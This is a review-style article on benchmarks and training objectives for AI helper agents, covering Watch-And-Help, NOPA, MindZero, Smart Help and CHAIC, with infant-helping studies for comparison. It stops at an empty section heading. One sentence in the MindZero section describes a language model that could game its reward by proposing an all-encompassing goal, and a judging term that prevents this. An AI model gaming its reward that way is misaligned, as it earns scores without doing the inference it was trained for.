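# Helping benchmarks and other-empowerment objectives for artificial agents

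## What do tests of helping in artificial agents measure?

Helping benchmarks are simulated tasks that score how well an artificial agent (a program that observes and acts in an environment) assists another agent. Other-empowerment objectives are used in training. They reward an agent for increasing another agent's control over its surroundings, and researchers then look at whether the trained agent behaves helpfully. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. Psychologists have run similar experiments, watching how infants and apes respond to a person in difficulty. Here, "helper" means the agent that gives help, and "partner" means the agent or person that receives it.

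In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) staged a scene for 18-month-old infants in which an adult accidentally drops a marker and tries but fails to reach it. They gave similar problems to three young chimpanzees. In one of these, shown in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*, the experimenter drops her sponge while cleaning a table. A child who picks up the marker and hands it over makes a simple movement that a program steering a robot arm could also learn, so the movement alone doesn't show what produced it.

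Psychologists call this instrumental helping, which means acting so that someone else can complete a practical goal. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, distinguishes it from sharing, which responds to someone's desire for a resource, and from comforting, which responds to emotional distress.

### Four components of a helpful act

Warneken and Tomasello distinguish the cognitive and motivational sides of helping. A helper has to know something about the other's goal and the current obstacle to it, and has to be motivated to help even though it takes effort and brings no immediate benefit. In Dunfield's account, a helper must recognise that another person has a problem, determine its cause, and be motivated to do something about it. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, add that a helper can know what someone wants without knowing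 how to bring it about. Together, these accounts imply that a successful act can reflect four things: noticing a need, inferring the goal, being able to act, and being motivated to act.

A child absorbed in a toy may never see the marker fall, and one who looks up may see only that the adult is annoyed, without understanding why. *Response*, a reply to a commentary on Dunfield's paper, points out that an emotional expression such as frustration can alert a child that something has gone wrong but does not reveal what the problem is or how to solve it.

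Goal inference means estimating what another agent is trying to achieve from what it does. An outstretched arm makes the goal fairly plain. To check that infants were responding to this cue, Warneken and Tomasello added a control condition with the same objects and people but no sign that anyone needed help, in which the adult threw the marker down on purpose. The marker lies on the floor in both conditions, so a helper that returns it after the deliberate throw has either inferred the wrong goal or not inferred one at all.

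In Bridgers and Gweon's account, being able to act includes finding the cause of the trouble, choosing an action that would remove it, and judging whether that action is feasible and permitted, as well as having the strength and reach to do it. Infants who saw an adult reach for his own cap rarely fetched it, and Bridgers and Gweon tentatively suggest that the infants were unsure whether they were allowed to touch a personal possession. A simulated helper can fail to act for a simpler reason, such as having learned where the marker should go but not how to let go of it.

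Finally, helping requires a motive. A child may see the marker fall, know that the adult wants it, have it within reach, and still go on playing.

Failure in such a test is therefore hard to interpret, since a gap in any of the four components produces the same inaction. Bridgers and Gweon warn against concluding that a child who does not help has no wish to. Success can also mislead, because a toddler who simply enjoys fetching things from the floor will return the marker, and so will a program with a fixed rule to carry every fallen object to the nearest hand. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, try to exclude such cases by definition. They count an act as helping only if it produces a result the partner is trying to achieve, the helper intends that result based on some assessment of the situation, and the helper could have done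 otherwise. They ask for control conditions to rule out accidental benefits. They deliberately leave the motive open, so a helper may care about the partner's welfare, enjoy feeling competent, or expect a favour in return.

*From action to ethics* points out that breaking helping into components assumes that social-cognitive abilities come first and make helping possible, an assumption that other approaches to child development do not share. This objection is weaker for artificial agents, because engineers can build goal inference and action planning as separate parts and test each alone.

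### State, action, policy and reward

OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* introduces reinforcement learning as a way of teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. Essentials of EAI Research's *Key Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in which, at each time step, the agent observes a state and selects an action according to its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward.

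In the dropped-marker example, a state is the situation at one moment, such as the marker on the floor, the adult's arm extended and the helper two steps away. An action is a single move, such as stepping forward or closing the agent's gripper. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "if a fallen object is within reach, grasp it". In practice, the policy is usually a large set of learned numbers used to compute a probability for each action. The reward is one number per step, say 1 when the marker is back in the adult's hand and 0 otherwise.

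Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe maximising total reward over the long run as the agent's sole objective. Small changes to the reward can therefore change the agent's behaviour a lot. Subtracting a little reward at each step makes a helper hurry, while giving a reward of 1 for every object lifted off the floor makes it also collect the markers people have thrown away.

### Benchmarks and intrinsic objectives

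*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), which presents a household helping benchmark, opens by comparing AI systems with young children. Citing Warneken and Tomasello, it says that young children recognise other people's goals by watching them and make plans to help even in novel situations, while the most advanced AI systems of the time still struggled with such basic social skills. The benchmark is meant to test two abilities, social perception and collaborative planning, which correspond to inferring the goal and being able to act. The other two components are built into the set-up. The test assigns the helper a partner who has a task to finish, so the helper never has to discover that anyone needs help, and it scores the helper on whether and how fast the task gets done.

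A benchmark here is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for what counts as success, which lets researchers compare agents by their scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". When a designer trains an agent with a reward for helping, the reward makes the agent "try", so by this definition a high score shows that it has the skill. The score cannot show that the agent would help without the reward, or while it had a task of its own to finish, because every trial in the test includes the incentive. Adding harder tasks of the same kind makes the test a better measure of skill but still doesn't test either of those cases.

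Experiments with children and apes can remove the incentive. Warneken and Tomasello gave infants neither reward nor praise for helping. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) compared rewarded with unrewarded trials and found that the reward made no difference. However, the absence of a reward from the experimenter does not show why a child helped, given the range of motives that Kopp and colleagues allow.

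The test does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns nothing without some reward. Researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether an agent helps when its reward does not refer to the partner's task. One option is an intrinsic objective, a reward that the agent computes from the situation, so nobody has to supply a new one for each task. A common example is a curiosity-like reward for exploring unfamiliar states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that intrinsic objectives may lead to antisocial behaviour when people are present, and instead proposes rewarding the helper for the partner's ability to change the environment.

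An intrinsic objective can be used to train a helper and a benchmark to measure it, so one study can use both. If the helper does well, the result is better evidence about its motive than a score earned by training on the benchmark's own reward, because the specific acts of help followed from a more general objective. Such help still falls short of spontaneous altruism, because the designer included the partner in the objective.

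Evaluators of AI systems draw a related distinction between capabilities and propensities, which are tendencies to behave in particular ways. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) say that AI evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and they propose a way to measure propensities. In standard models of ability, more is always better, and the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve. For a propensity, they multiply a rising S-curve by a falling one, so success is likely within a band and less likely on either side of it. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an agent can choose badly by being either too cautious or not cautious enough.

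Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to make claims about things the system does not know. They did not test helpfulness, but an agent seems able to have too little or too much of that as well. It could leave the marker on the floor, or it could return the marker that the adult discarded. A benchmark in which the partner always needs help detects only too little helpfulness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also kept their questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect tendency rather than lack of ability. A test of the motive to help would need the same precaution.

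### Inferring the goal or leaving it open

A designer who does not know what the partner wants can build a helper in two ways. The first is to have the helper watch the partner, estimate the goal that best explains her behaviour, and act to achieve it. Estimating a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Watch-And-Help* also tests goal inference. This approach depends on the estimate being right, because a helper that pursues a mistaken goal can do worse than one that does nothing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that people act in ways that do not serve their own goals. They may also not know their goals, or may change their minds.

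Alternatively, a helper can leave the partner's goal open and make the partner more able to pursue it, whatever it is. *AvE* (2020) describes a helper that increases a person's ability to affect the environment through actions, for example by clearing a path rather than carrying the person to a destination. Training such a helper requires a numerical measure of the partner's control, which researchers take from information theory.

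Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the partner stands before two doors and is equally likely to try the left or the right.

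| Situation | Entropy of the room she ends up in | Mutual information between her action and the room |
|---|---|---|
| Both doors work | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each door leads to the wrong room one time in ten | 1 bit | about 0.53 bits |
| A random mechanism picks the room whatever she does | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The left door jams and she always ends up on the right | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two measures differ because, with the random mechanism, the partner's future is as varied as it was with two working doors, but she has no control over it. Empowerment, which is based on mutual information, is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about its future state. A helper that frees the jammed door raises the partner's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit without knowing which room she wants to enter.

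This quantity is meaningful for any pattern of behaviour, whether or not the partner pursues a consistent goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore claims that its method needs only one structural assumption, that the environment contains something identifiable as the person's actions.

Both kinds of helper might hand over the marker in the opening scene. A helper that infers goals would do so because it estimated, from the reaching arm, that the adult wanted the marker. A helper that tries to increase what the adult can do would hand it over if he could bring about more with a marker than without one. The two could behave differently in the control condition, where the adult has thrown the marker away. The goal-inferring helper, if its inference works, would leave the marker on the floor. A helper that maximises a measure of everything the adult *could* do with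 a marker would have the same reason to return it whether he dropped it or threw it away, because the measure doesn't take his intention into account. A measure based on what he tends to do might distinguish the two cases, if his habits show that he has no more use for the marker.

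## How does Watch-And-Help test goal inference and assistance?

A helper can fail by misreading its partner's goal or by inferring the goal correctly and then acting badly. Watch-And-Help, a household benchmark that Puig and colleagues presented in 2021, divides each task into two stages so that researchers can measure goal inference and assistance separately. In the Watch stage, the helper sees one recording of the partner completing a chore, such as setting a table, and estimates the partner's goal. In the Help stage, both agents start in a different apartment with the objects in new places, and the helper must help the partner reach the same goal in as few steps as possible.

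The helper can't succeed by imitation because it works in a different apartment from the one in the recording. Suppose the recording shows the partner taking two plates from a cabinet beside the stove and putting them on the table. In the new apartment the plates may be in another room, so a helper that repeated her route wouldn't find them. It has to pursue the same goal, getting two plates onto the table, in a new way.

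### The apartments and the simulated partner

The tasks take place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator that Puig and colleagues built by extending VirtualHome so that several agents could act at once. It has seven apartments, two of which appear only in the Help stage of the tests. An agent can walk one metre per step and can open, close, pick up or put down objects it can see, which gives it about 167 possible actions per step on average. The simulator can produce camera images, but the helpers in the study instead received a scene graph, which lists the visible objects and how they relate to each other, such as "apple inside fridge". Their scores therefore don't measure how well they recognise objects by sight.

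The partner, which Puig and colleagues call Alice, is also a program. It is given its goal but can't see into other rooms or closed containers, so for each object it keeps a probability for every place the object could be. These probabilities start out equal. If Alice opens a cabinet and finds only an apple, the program rules out the cabinet as the wine glass's location and raises the probabilities of the other places.

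At every step, the program samples one possible arrangement of the home from these probabilities. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a good order of subgoals, a method that simulates many possible sequences and explores the promising ones further. A second planner works backwards from the chosen subgoal until it reaches an action that she can take now. She takes that action, and the program plans again from what she then sees. Replanning takes about 0.05 seconds and lets her adjust to the helper. If the helper has already put a plate on the table, she moves on to the next item.

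Puig and colleagues checked whether this program behaves like a person. Eight people watched replays of tasks performed by the program and by human players, and rated how human the behaviour looked on a five-point scale. The program averaged 3.38 and the human players 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raters noticed that the program occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order. Six other people performed 30 of the tasks themselves and needed slightly fewer steps than the program, but this difference was not significant either. With such small samples, these tests are better at ruling out a large gap than a moderate one.

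### Goals and scores

A goal is a list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the final arrangement, with a count for each. For example, a goal might be "two plates on the dinner table and one wine glass on the dinner table." Any plate counts, because a predicate specifies only a kind of object. Each goal has 2 to 8 predicates, and the 30 types of predicate belong to five household activities.

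| Activity | Predicate types | Final arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the table | 4 | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table |
| Washing dishes | 4 | The same four kinds of tableware in the dishwasher |
| Putting groceries away | 7 | Seven kinds of food and drink in the fridge |
| Preparing a meal | 8 | The same seven kinds, and a coffee pot, on the dinner table |
| Reading with a snack | 7 | Five of those kinds on the coffee table, and the partner on the sofa with a book |

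Puig and colleagues created 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each, plus 5,303 recordings used only to train goal inference. The test goals combine predicates in ways that never occur in training. Each goal in the first test set takes its predicates from one activity, while each goal in the second takes them from two, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. The helper is given the partner's true goal during training but has only the recording during testing. A trial succeeds when every predicate in the partner's goal is true and fails if this hasn't happened after 250 steps.

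Success rate is the share of trials that end in success. Speedup compares the time she needs alone with the time the two need together:

speedup = (steps alone ÷ steps with the helper) − 1

If the partner needs 100 steps alone and 80 with the helper, the speedup is 100/80 − 1 = 0.25. A value of 1 means the helper halved the time, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it slowed the partner down. The third score, cumulative reward, combines speed and success. Each step subtracts 0.004 and reaching the goal adds 1, so a success in T steps scores 1 − 0.004T and a failure scores −1. In the example, the helper raises the reward from 0.60 to 0.68.

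Average speedup overstates the benefit of a helper whose results vary a lot. Cutting one task from 100 steps to 50 gives a speedup of 1, and lengthening another from 50 steps to 100 gives −0.5. The average speedup is 0.25, even though the partner takes 150 steps in total with or without help.

### Estimating the goal and acting on it

For the Watch stage, Puig and colleagues trained a neural network that processes each state in the recording, combines the states over time, and estimates a count for each of the 30 predicates. They measured its precision (the share of predicted predicates that were correct) and recall (the share of true predicates it found). They also tried giving the network other information.

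| Input to the network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All states in the recording | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Final state only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The partner's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All states, two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Chance | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The network did fairly well from the final state alone because every recording ends with the goal achieved. A laid table is much stronger evidence of a goal than Warneken and Tomasello's infants had, who saw an adult try and fail. The partner's actions make inference even easier, because an action such as putting a plate on the table corresponds almost directly to a predicate. The drop to 0.68 and 0.64 on mixed activities suggests that the network had partly learned which predicates usually go together. Puig and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the combinations it saw in training.

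For the Help stage, Watch-And-Help compares several ways of acting on the estimated goal. Every helper except the random one first chooses a subgoal, such as putting one plate on the table, and then chooses the actions to achieve it.

| Helper | How it chooses subgoals | How it chooses actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Tree search | Backward planning | Effective help |
| Hybrid | Learned policy | Backward planning | Effective help |
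| Fully learned | Learned policy | Learned policy | No better than random |
| Random | None | At random | No significant difference from the partner alone |

The fully learned helper and the hybrid use the same learned policy to choose subgoals, and it usually chose reasonable ones. The fully learned helper failed at carrying them out. It would pick up the right object and then fail to put it where it belonged, even after training on 100,000 episodes of grabbing objects and 26,000 of placing them. A score for the Help stage alone would not distinguish this inability to carry out subgoals from a failure to understand the partner.

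The random helper shows the opposite problem, because it sometimes speeds up the task without knowing the goal. When it opens a container, its partner can see what is inside and stop searching. In an example from Puig and colleagues, the partner is looking for wine and finds it when the helper happens to open the right cabinet. A capable helper could do this deliberately.

Collaboration alone can't verify that a helper understands its partner's goal, although *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, calls Watch-And-Help an important benchmark because it verifies understanding this way. In the two cases above, one helper had a usable estimate of the goal and failed, while another had no usable estimate and sometimes helped. A better check is to run the same planner with the partner's true goal, the inferred goal and a random goal, so that only the goal varies, as Puig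 and colleagues did. The planner helped most with the true goal, partly because it also predicted which subgoal the partner would pursue next and chose a different one. It still helped effectively with the inferred goal.

On the second test set, where each goal mixes two activities, the partner alone finished 95.4% of the tasks in time. When the planner helped based on an inferred goal, the two finished 88.6%, though they were faster on average, with a speedup of 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to poorer goal estimates. Someone who mainly wanted the chores finished might do better without this helper.

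### When the helper has the wrong goal

When given a random goal, the planner became counterproductive and often undid what its partner had already done. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all trials, and in 65% of those that involved putting groceries away or preparing a meal. The second figure is probably higher because the activities overlap. Food can belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, depending on the activity, while tableware has only two possible destinations, so a wrong guess about the activity is more likely to misplace food than tableware.

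This harm depends on the helper being skilled. The random helper also lacked the right goal, but it barely changed the partner's speed because it rarely completed anything. A planner that can reliably find a wine glass and carry it to the dishwasher can put it back every time the partner takes it out. Improving a helper's ability to act without improving its goal inference can therefore make it worse to work with.

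Puig and colleagues describe a case in which the partner wants a wine glass on the dinner table, but the helper wrongly believes that she wants it in the dishwasher. Each keeps moving the glass back, and the simulated partner never breaks out of the loop. Both plan sensibly for the goals they have, but the helper settled on its goal after the recording and never reconsidered. When the partner keeps retrieving the glass, the helper has good evidence that its goal is wrong. Puig and colleagues propose that future helpers use such corrections to revise their estimates.

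Even a helper with the right goal can hinder its partner. The planners choose destinations without working out exact paths, so the helper sometimes blocks the partner's route. The helper can also leave the partner with a false belief. In one example, the helper takes an apple from a cabinet, and the partner, who remembers seeing it there, goes back to fetch it.

To test whether the results held with real people, Puig and colleagues recruited 12 participants to control the partner in 90 trials, using the same 30 tasks that people had performed alone. In each trial, a participant worked with the planner, the hybrid or the planner with a random goal, then rated from 1 to 7 how much the helper had known about the goal, how helpful it had been and how much they would trust it. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated partner, and the ratings agreed with the measured performance.

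The exception was the helper with a random goal, which scored significantly better with people than with the program (p = 0.03). People recognised the conflict and worked around it. In the wine-glass task, a human player put everything else in place before returning to the glass. This worked partly because a trial ends as soon as every predicate is true, so the helper had no chance to take the glass away again. In a real home, the helper could still remove the glass after the table was set. The simulated partner therefore exaggerates the harm because it doesn't adapt as people did, but the rule for ending a trial also hides some of the harm.

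Participants in these trials chose actions from an on-screen menu. The position paper *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) accepts that Watch-And-Help demonstrates collaboration in simulation and describes a critical need for interfaces that would let such agents act in the physical world.

### Inferring the goal while helping

Online Watch-And-Help, in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), places the helper in the apartment with its partner without first showing it a recording. The helper has to infer her goal from what she is doing while it decides how to help. Because it knows almost nothing about the goal at the start, acting on an early guess risks the conflicts described above, but if it waits until the goal is obvious, there is little left to help with.

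The tasks again involve tableware, dishes, groceries, meals and snacks, and allow 661 goals. Filling the dishwasher and stocking the fridge account for 630 of these, because each accepts any mix of three to seven objects drawn from four kinds. The helper may be unsure which objects the partner needs, how many, and where they should go. The setup is easier than the original benchmark in one respect, because both agents can see the state of the whole home.

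NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance) considers several possible goals at once. A neural network compares the state of the home at the start of the task with its current state and proposes 20 goals that fit the changes so far. Puig and colleagues trained the network on episodes in which the partner worked alone. They gave it only these two states because a helper changes the order in which things happen, and a network that relied on the full sequence might do poorly once a helper joined.

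A planner then predicts the partner's next 15 steps under each of the 20 goals. Whenever the partner acts, the helper discards every goal whose predicted plan does not include that action. If no goals are left, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 new ones. This is a form of inverse planning, which judges a possible goal by whether someone pursuing it would act as the partner has acted.

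In one example, the partner is setting a kitchen table for three people. At step 2 she walks towards the dishwasher, and the helper drops goals involving the apples and salmon nearby. At step 8 she picks up a fork, which makes it very likely that she is setting a table for at least one person, and the helper takes its first action, going to fetch a plate. At step 10 she walks to the kitchen table, which shows where the plate should go. The number of place settings becomes clear later, as she collects more items.

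The helper chooses its actions by giving each possible subgoal e a value:

V(e) = w₁ · p(e) · max(Lₚ − Lₕ, 0) − w₂ · Lₕ − w₃ · D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining hypotheses in which the subgoal occurs, and Lₚ and Lₕ are the numbers of steps the partner and the helper would need to reach it. D(e) is how much further the subgoal would take the home from its initial state. The first term is the expected time saved, the second is the helper's own effort, and the third discourages the helper from moving things unnecessarily. The weights are 1, 1 and 5.

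The subgoals include intermediate steps, such as the partner holding a plate, which are useful when the final goal is uncertain. Suppose the partner picks up a plate at step 12 in all 20 hypotheses, then at step 15 puts it on the kitchen table in half of them and on the coffee table in the other half. The helper could hand her a plate in 4 steps or put one on either table in 6. Leaving out the third term, handing it over has a value of 1 × (12 − 4) − 4 = 4, and putting it on either table has a value of 0.5 × (15 − 6) − 6 = −1.5. The helper therefore gives her the plate and lets her decide where it goes.

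Doing nothing has a value of 0 under this formula, because an arrangement that already holds takes no steps and changes nothing. A helper therefore waits when all its other options have negative values. The third term can also make tidying up worthwhile. If the helper has fetched a fork and then learns that the partner has enough, putting the fork back reduces the disturbance and can have a positive value. When Puig and colleagues removed this term, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. Speedup fell only slightly, so measuring speed alone would have mostly missed this difference.

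NOPA was tested on 100 episodes in two apartments that it had not seen in training. A helper that knew the true goal reached an average speedup of 1.29, which serves as an upper bound. On a single task, a speedup of 1.29 would mean finishing in about 44% of the time the partner needs alone. Among the helpers that had to infer the goal, NOPA had the highest speedup, ahead of the original benchmark's planner, which acted at each step on the goal the network rated most probable. The advantage grew when the network was trained on only 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and so made more mistakes. Keeping several hypotheses seems to matter most when the goal estimates are poor, as they would be for a helper in an unfamiliar home.

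Puig and colleagues also tested a helper they labelled "Empowerment". At each step it draws 20 goals at random, predicts plans for all of them, and works on the most common subgoal. Its speedup was low, and they conclude that effective assistance requires online goal inference. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that ignoring the partner's actions makes a helper less effective when those actions reveal a lot about what she wants. The helper doesn't compute the partner's empowerment, and it still needs a list of possible goals to draw from, so the experiment doesn't test the other-empowerment objectives used elsewhere.

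NOPA again came first in an experiment with people. Ten participants completed 40 trials on 10 of the test episodes, either alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the planner that used the single most probable goal, or the planner with a random goal. NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated partner (p = 0.40). Ten episodes are too few to establish that the two speedups are equal, but the results give no sign that NOPA depends on having a simulated partner.

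### Learning to infer goals without labels

NOPA's network learned from episodes in which the true goal was known. A simulator can easily supply such episodes because it assigns the goals, but recordings from a real home don't come with a record of what people were trying to do. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to infer goals from behaviour alone and tested them on Online Watch-And-Help and in a gridworld where a person moves blocks.

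The model reads a description of the home and of the partner's actions so far, then writes down several possible goals with a probability for each. A second, larger language model judges how likely the observed actions would be if each goal were the true one, and how plausible the goal is to begin with. The first model earns a reward computed from these judgements:

R = Σ qᵢ · [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

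The probability that the model gives to goal i is qᵢ. The first sum is high when the model gives most of its probability to plausible goals that would explain the partner's actions. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and it rewards the model for spreading probability over more than one goal.

Together these terms push the model towards the right degree of confidence. Suppose it has proposed two goals, and multiplying each goal's plausibility by the likelihood of the actions under that goal gives 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Using natural logarithms, the model scores log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it puts all the probability on the first goal, and about −1.06 if it splits the probability evenly. It gets the best score, log 0.4 ≈ −0.92, by giving the first goal a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25, which are the probabilities Bayes'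 rule assigns if one of the two goals is the true one.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on speedup. The full method reached a speedup of 19.1% (0.191 on the scale used above) with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. Without the plausibility judgement, the speedup was 17.0%. This judgement stops the model from exploiting the reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the home, which would account for almost any action. Allowing only one hypothesis reduced the speedup to 10.3%, and removing the entropy term reduced it to 5.2%. The last two results agree with NOPA's finding that committing to a goal too early makes help less effective.

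The household comparison used the helping planner from NOPA throughout and changed only the source of the goal estimates.

| Source of the goal estimates | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero with Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3% |
| MindZero with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% |
| MindZero with Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |

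Training made a large difference to Qwen3-4B, but the 1.4-percentage-point gap between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash on 16 test episodes is too small to show that either is better. Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended reasoning so that they could respond in real time, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. MindZero has a clearer advantage in computation, since the trained Qwen3-4B used less than a fifth as much as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

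That larger Qwen model was also the judge during training, so the small model learned from a judge that gave less useful help when it estimated the goals itself. This may have worked because judging a proposed goal is easier than proposing a good one. Nobody labelled the true goals, but the method depends on the common sense of a much larger model. The prompt also lists the five possible task types and states that all the objects go to the same place, which narrows the search considerably.

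Llama-3.2-3B gained little from MindZero training as a source of goals for the helper, producing a speedup of only 4.3%. Yet after the same training, it correctly answered 77.8% of questions on a separate test about what a person in a household wants and believes, more than Qwen3-4B at 72.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small speedup to an extra stage of training that Llama-3.2-3B needed before it could write goals in the required format, which seems to have also taught it some poor guesses. A model's accuracy on questions about other people's goals was a poor guide to how useful it would be to a helper. The questions require a choice between two given options at one moment, while helping requires the model to come up with the options itself and revise them as the partner acts.

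MindZero's 19.1% is not comparable to the 1.29, or 129%, that a helper with the true goal achieved in the NOPA experiments. Zhang and colleagues used 16 newly generated episodes instead of NOPA's 100, left out the snack task and limited what the agents could see. They also don't report how fast a helper with the true goal would be under these conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible benefit MindZero captured.

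There was also a trial in which 12 students controlled the partner on four household tasks. The average speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference was not significant (p = 0.24), but with only four tasks, only a large difference would have reached significance. MindZero saved time on every task, with speedups from 7.6% to 37.5%. Qwen3-4B without the training averaged 2.6% and slowed people down on two tasks. On one of them, participants needed 47 steps alone and 58 with the helper.

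## What do later assistance benchmarks add?

In Watch-And-Help and its online version, the partner can do every part of the chore herself, makes no mistakes and never speaks, so the helper mostly saves her time. Later benchmarks change this setup, and each change makes a different part of helping measurable. Some give the partner a disability or let her make errors, some let her talk with the helper, and others replace the chore with a need she hasn't put into words.

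### Partners who can't do everything themselves

A partner with a disability needs help with some steps and not others, so *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires the helper to estimate both what its partner can do and what she wants. The tasks are making breakfast, making coffee and putting things away in simulated kitchens. Six numbers describe the partner's abilities: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. She has either full abilities or a single limitation. A program controls her and plans as if she could do everything, so she may carry a potato to a microwave she can't open. The helper sees whether her last action worked, which gives it evidence about her limits.

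During training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but loses 30 if she could have completed it herself, so unnecessary help lowers its score by 10. When Cao and colleagues applied this penalty from the start, the helper learned to do very little, and the pair finished only 18% of the tasks, compared with 42% without the penalty. They got better results by first training the helper without the penalty and adding it later.

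Two of the scores are specific to this problem. The helping rate is the share of occasions on which the partner needed help and got it. Helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the partner couldn't have managed alone. It is averaged over all tasks, and a failed task counts as 0. If the helper opens the microwave for a partner who can't, and later switches it off although she could have done that herself, the helping necessity for that task is 1/2.

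| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.345 | 0.382 | 0.381 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.496 |
| Trained with the penalty added later | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.506 |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.678 |

The late penalty made help more selective with almost no reduction in completed tasks. However, the necessity figures don't fit the definition. A failed task contributes 0 and a successful one at most 1, so necessity can't exceed the share of tasks completed, yet it does in three of the five rows. Cao and colleagues must have calculated it another way, which makes the gain from 0.455 to 0.498 hard to interpret. They justify the penalty by citing people's self-esteem and need for practice, but every partner was simulated, so the experiment can't show that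 30 points is the right penalty for unwanted help.

Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, presented a related benchmark, CHAIC, in which the helper has to recognise its partner's difficulties through its own camera. Four partners have physical limits: a child 1.2 metres tall, a wheelchair user who can be blocked by furniture, a frail person with a sixth of normal strength, and someone walking a bicycle while looking after a child who may run off. In each of eight tasks, the pair has to find certain objects and carry them to a particular place within a time limit. One task has a partner without physical limits for comparison. An action beyond the partner's limits may still succeed, but the chance of success falls quickly the further it exceeds them.

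The main score in CHAIC is the transport rate, the share of wanted objects that either agent delivers. Goal inference accuracy is the share of objects the helper moved that the partner wanted. Fetching the wrong things lowers accuracy, but fetching things the partner could easily have fetched herself doesn't. Du and colleagues also report how much of the completed work the helper did, and treat a larger share as better. Smart Help's reward would deduct points for some of the same behaviour.

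In the task with the wheelchair user and the obstacles, a helper following handwritten rules and one using GPT-4 reached similar transport rates, 0.44 and 0.42, but the first did 19% of the completed work and the second 45%. Du and colleagues think a sensible helper would clear the obstacles first so that the partner could move freely. The helpers based on language models often carried objects on their own instead. These deliveries raise the transport rate even though the partner is still stuck.

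Among helpers that were not told the goal, the GPT-4 helper, which had a separate module for recognising the partner's actions, achieved the highest transport rate in six of the eight tasks. In the task with objects on high shelves, the child delivered 30% of the objects alone, 38% with the GPT-4 helper and 49% with a helper that knew the goal. The main difficulty was working out what the partner wanted. The GPT-4 helper's goal inference accuracy ranged from 25% to 74% across tasks. Its action-recognition module was 86% accurate on test clips, but during the tasks walls and distance often hid part of the action.

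A second helper used GPT-4o, which can take images as input. In the task where objects had to go to a high place, the pair delivered 26% of them, compared with 28% for the partner alone and 33% with a helper that acted at random. These differences are small next to standard errors of four or five percentage points, but Du and colleagues saw that the GPT-4o helper added little in such tasks because it followed the partner around waiting to learn what she wanted, moved nothing, and sometimes got in her way. All these results date from mid-2024 and so come from older models.

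Du and colleagues also trained a helper with the Smart Help method. In five of the eight tasks, the helper and its partner together delivered less than the partner did alone. Du and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of reinforcement learning from images. In the original Smart Help work, the helper received a list of objects and their states instead.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

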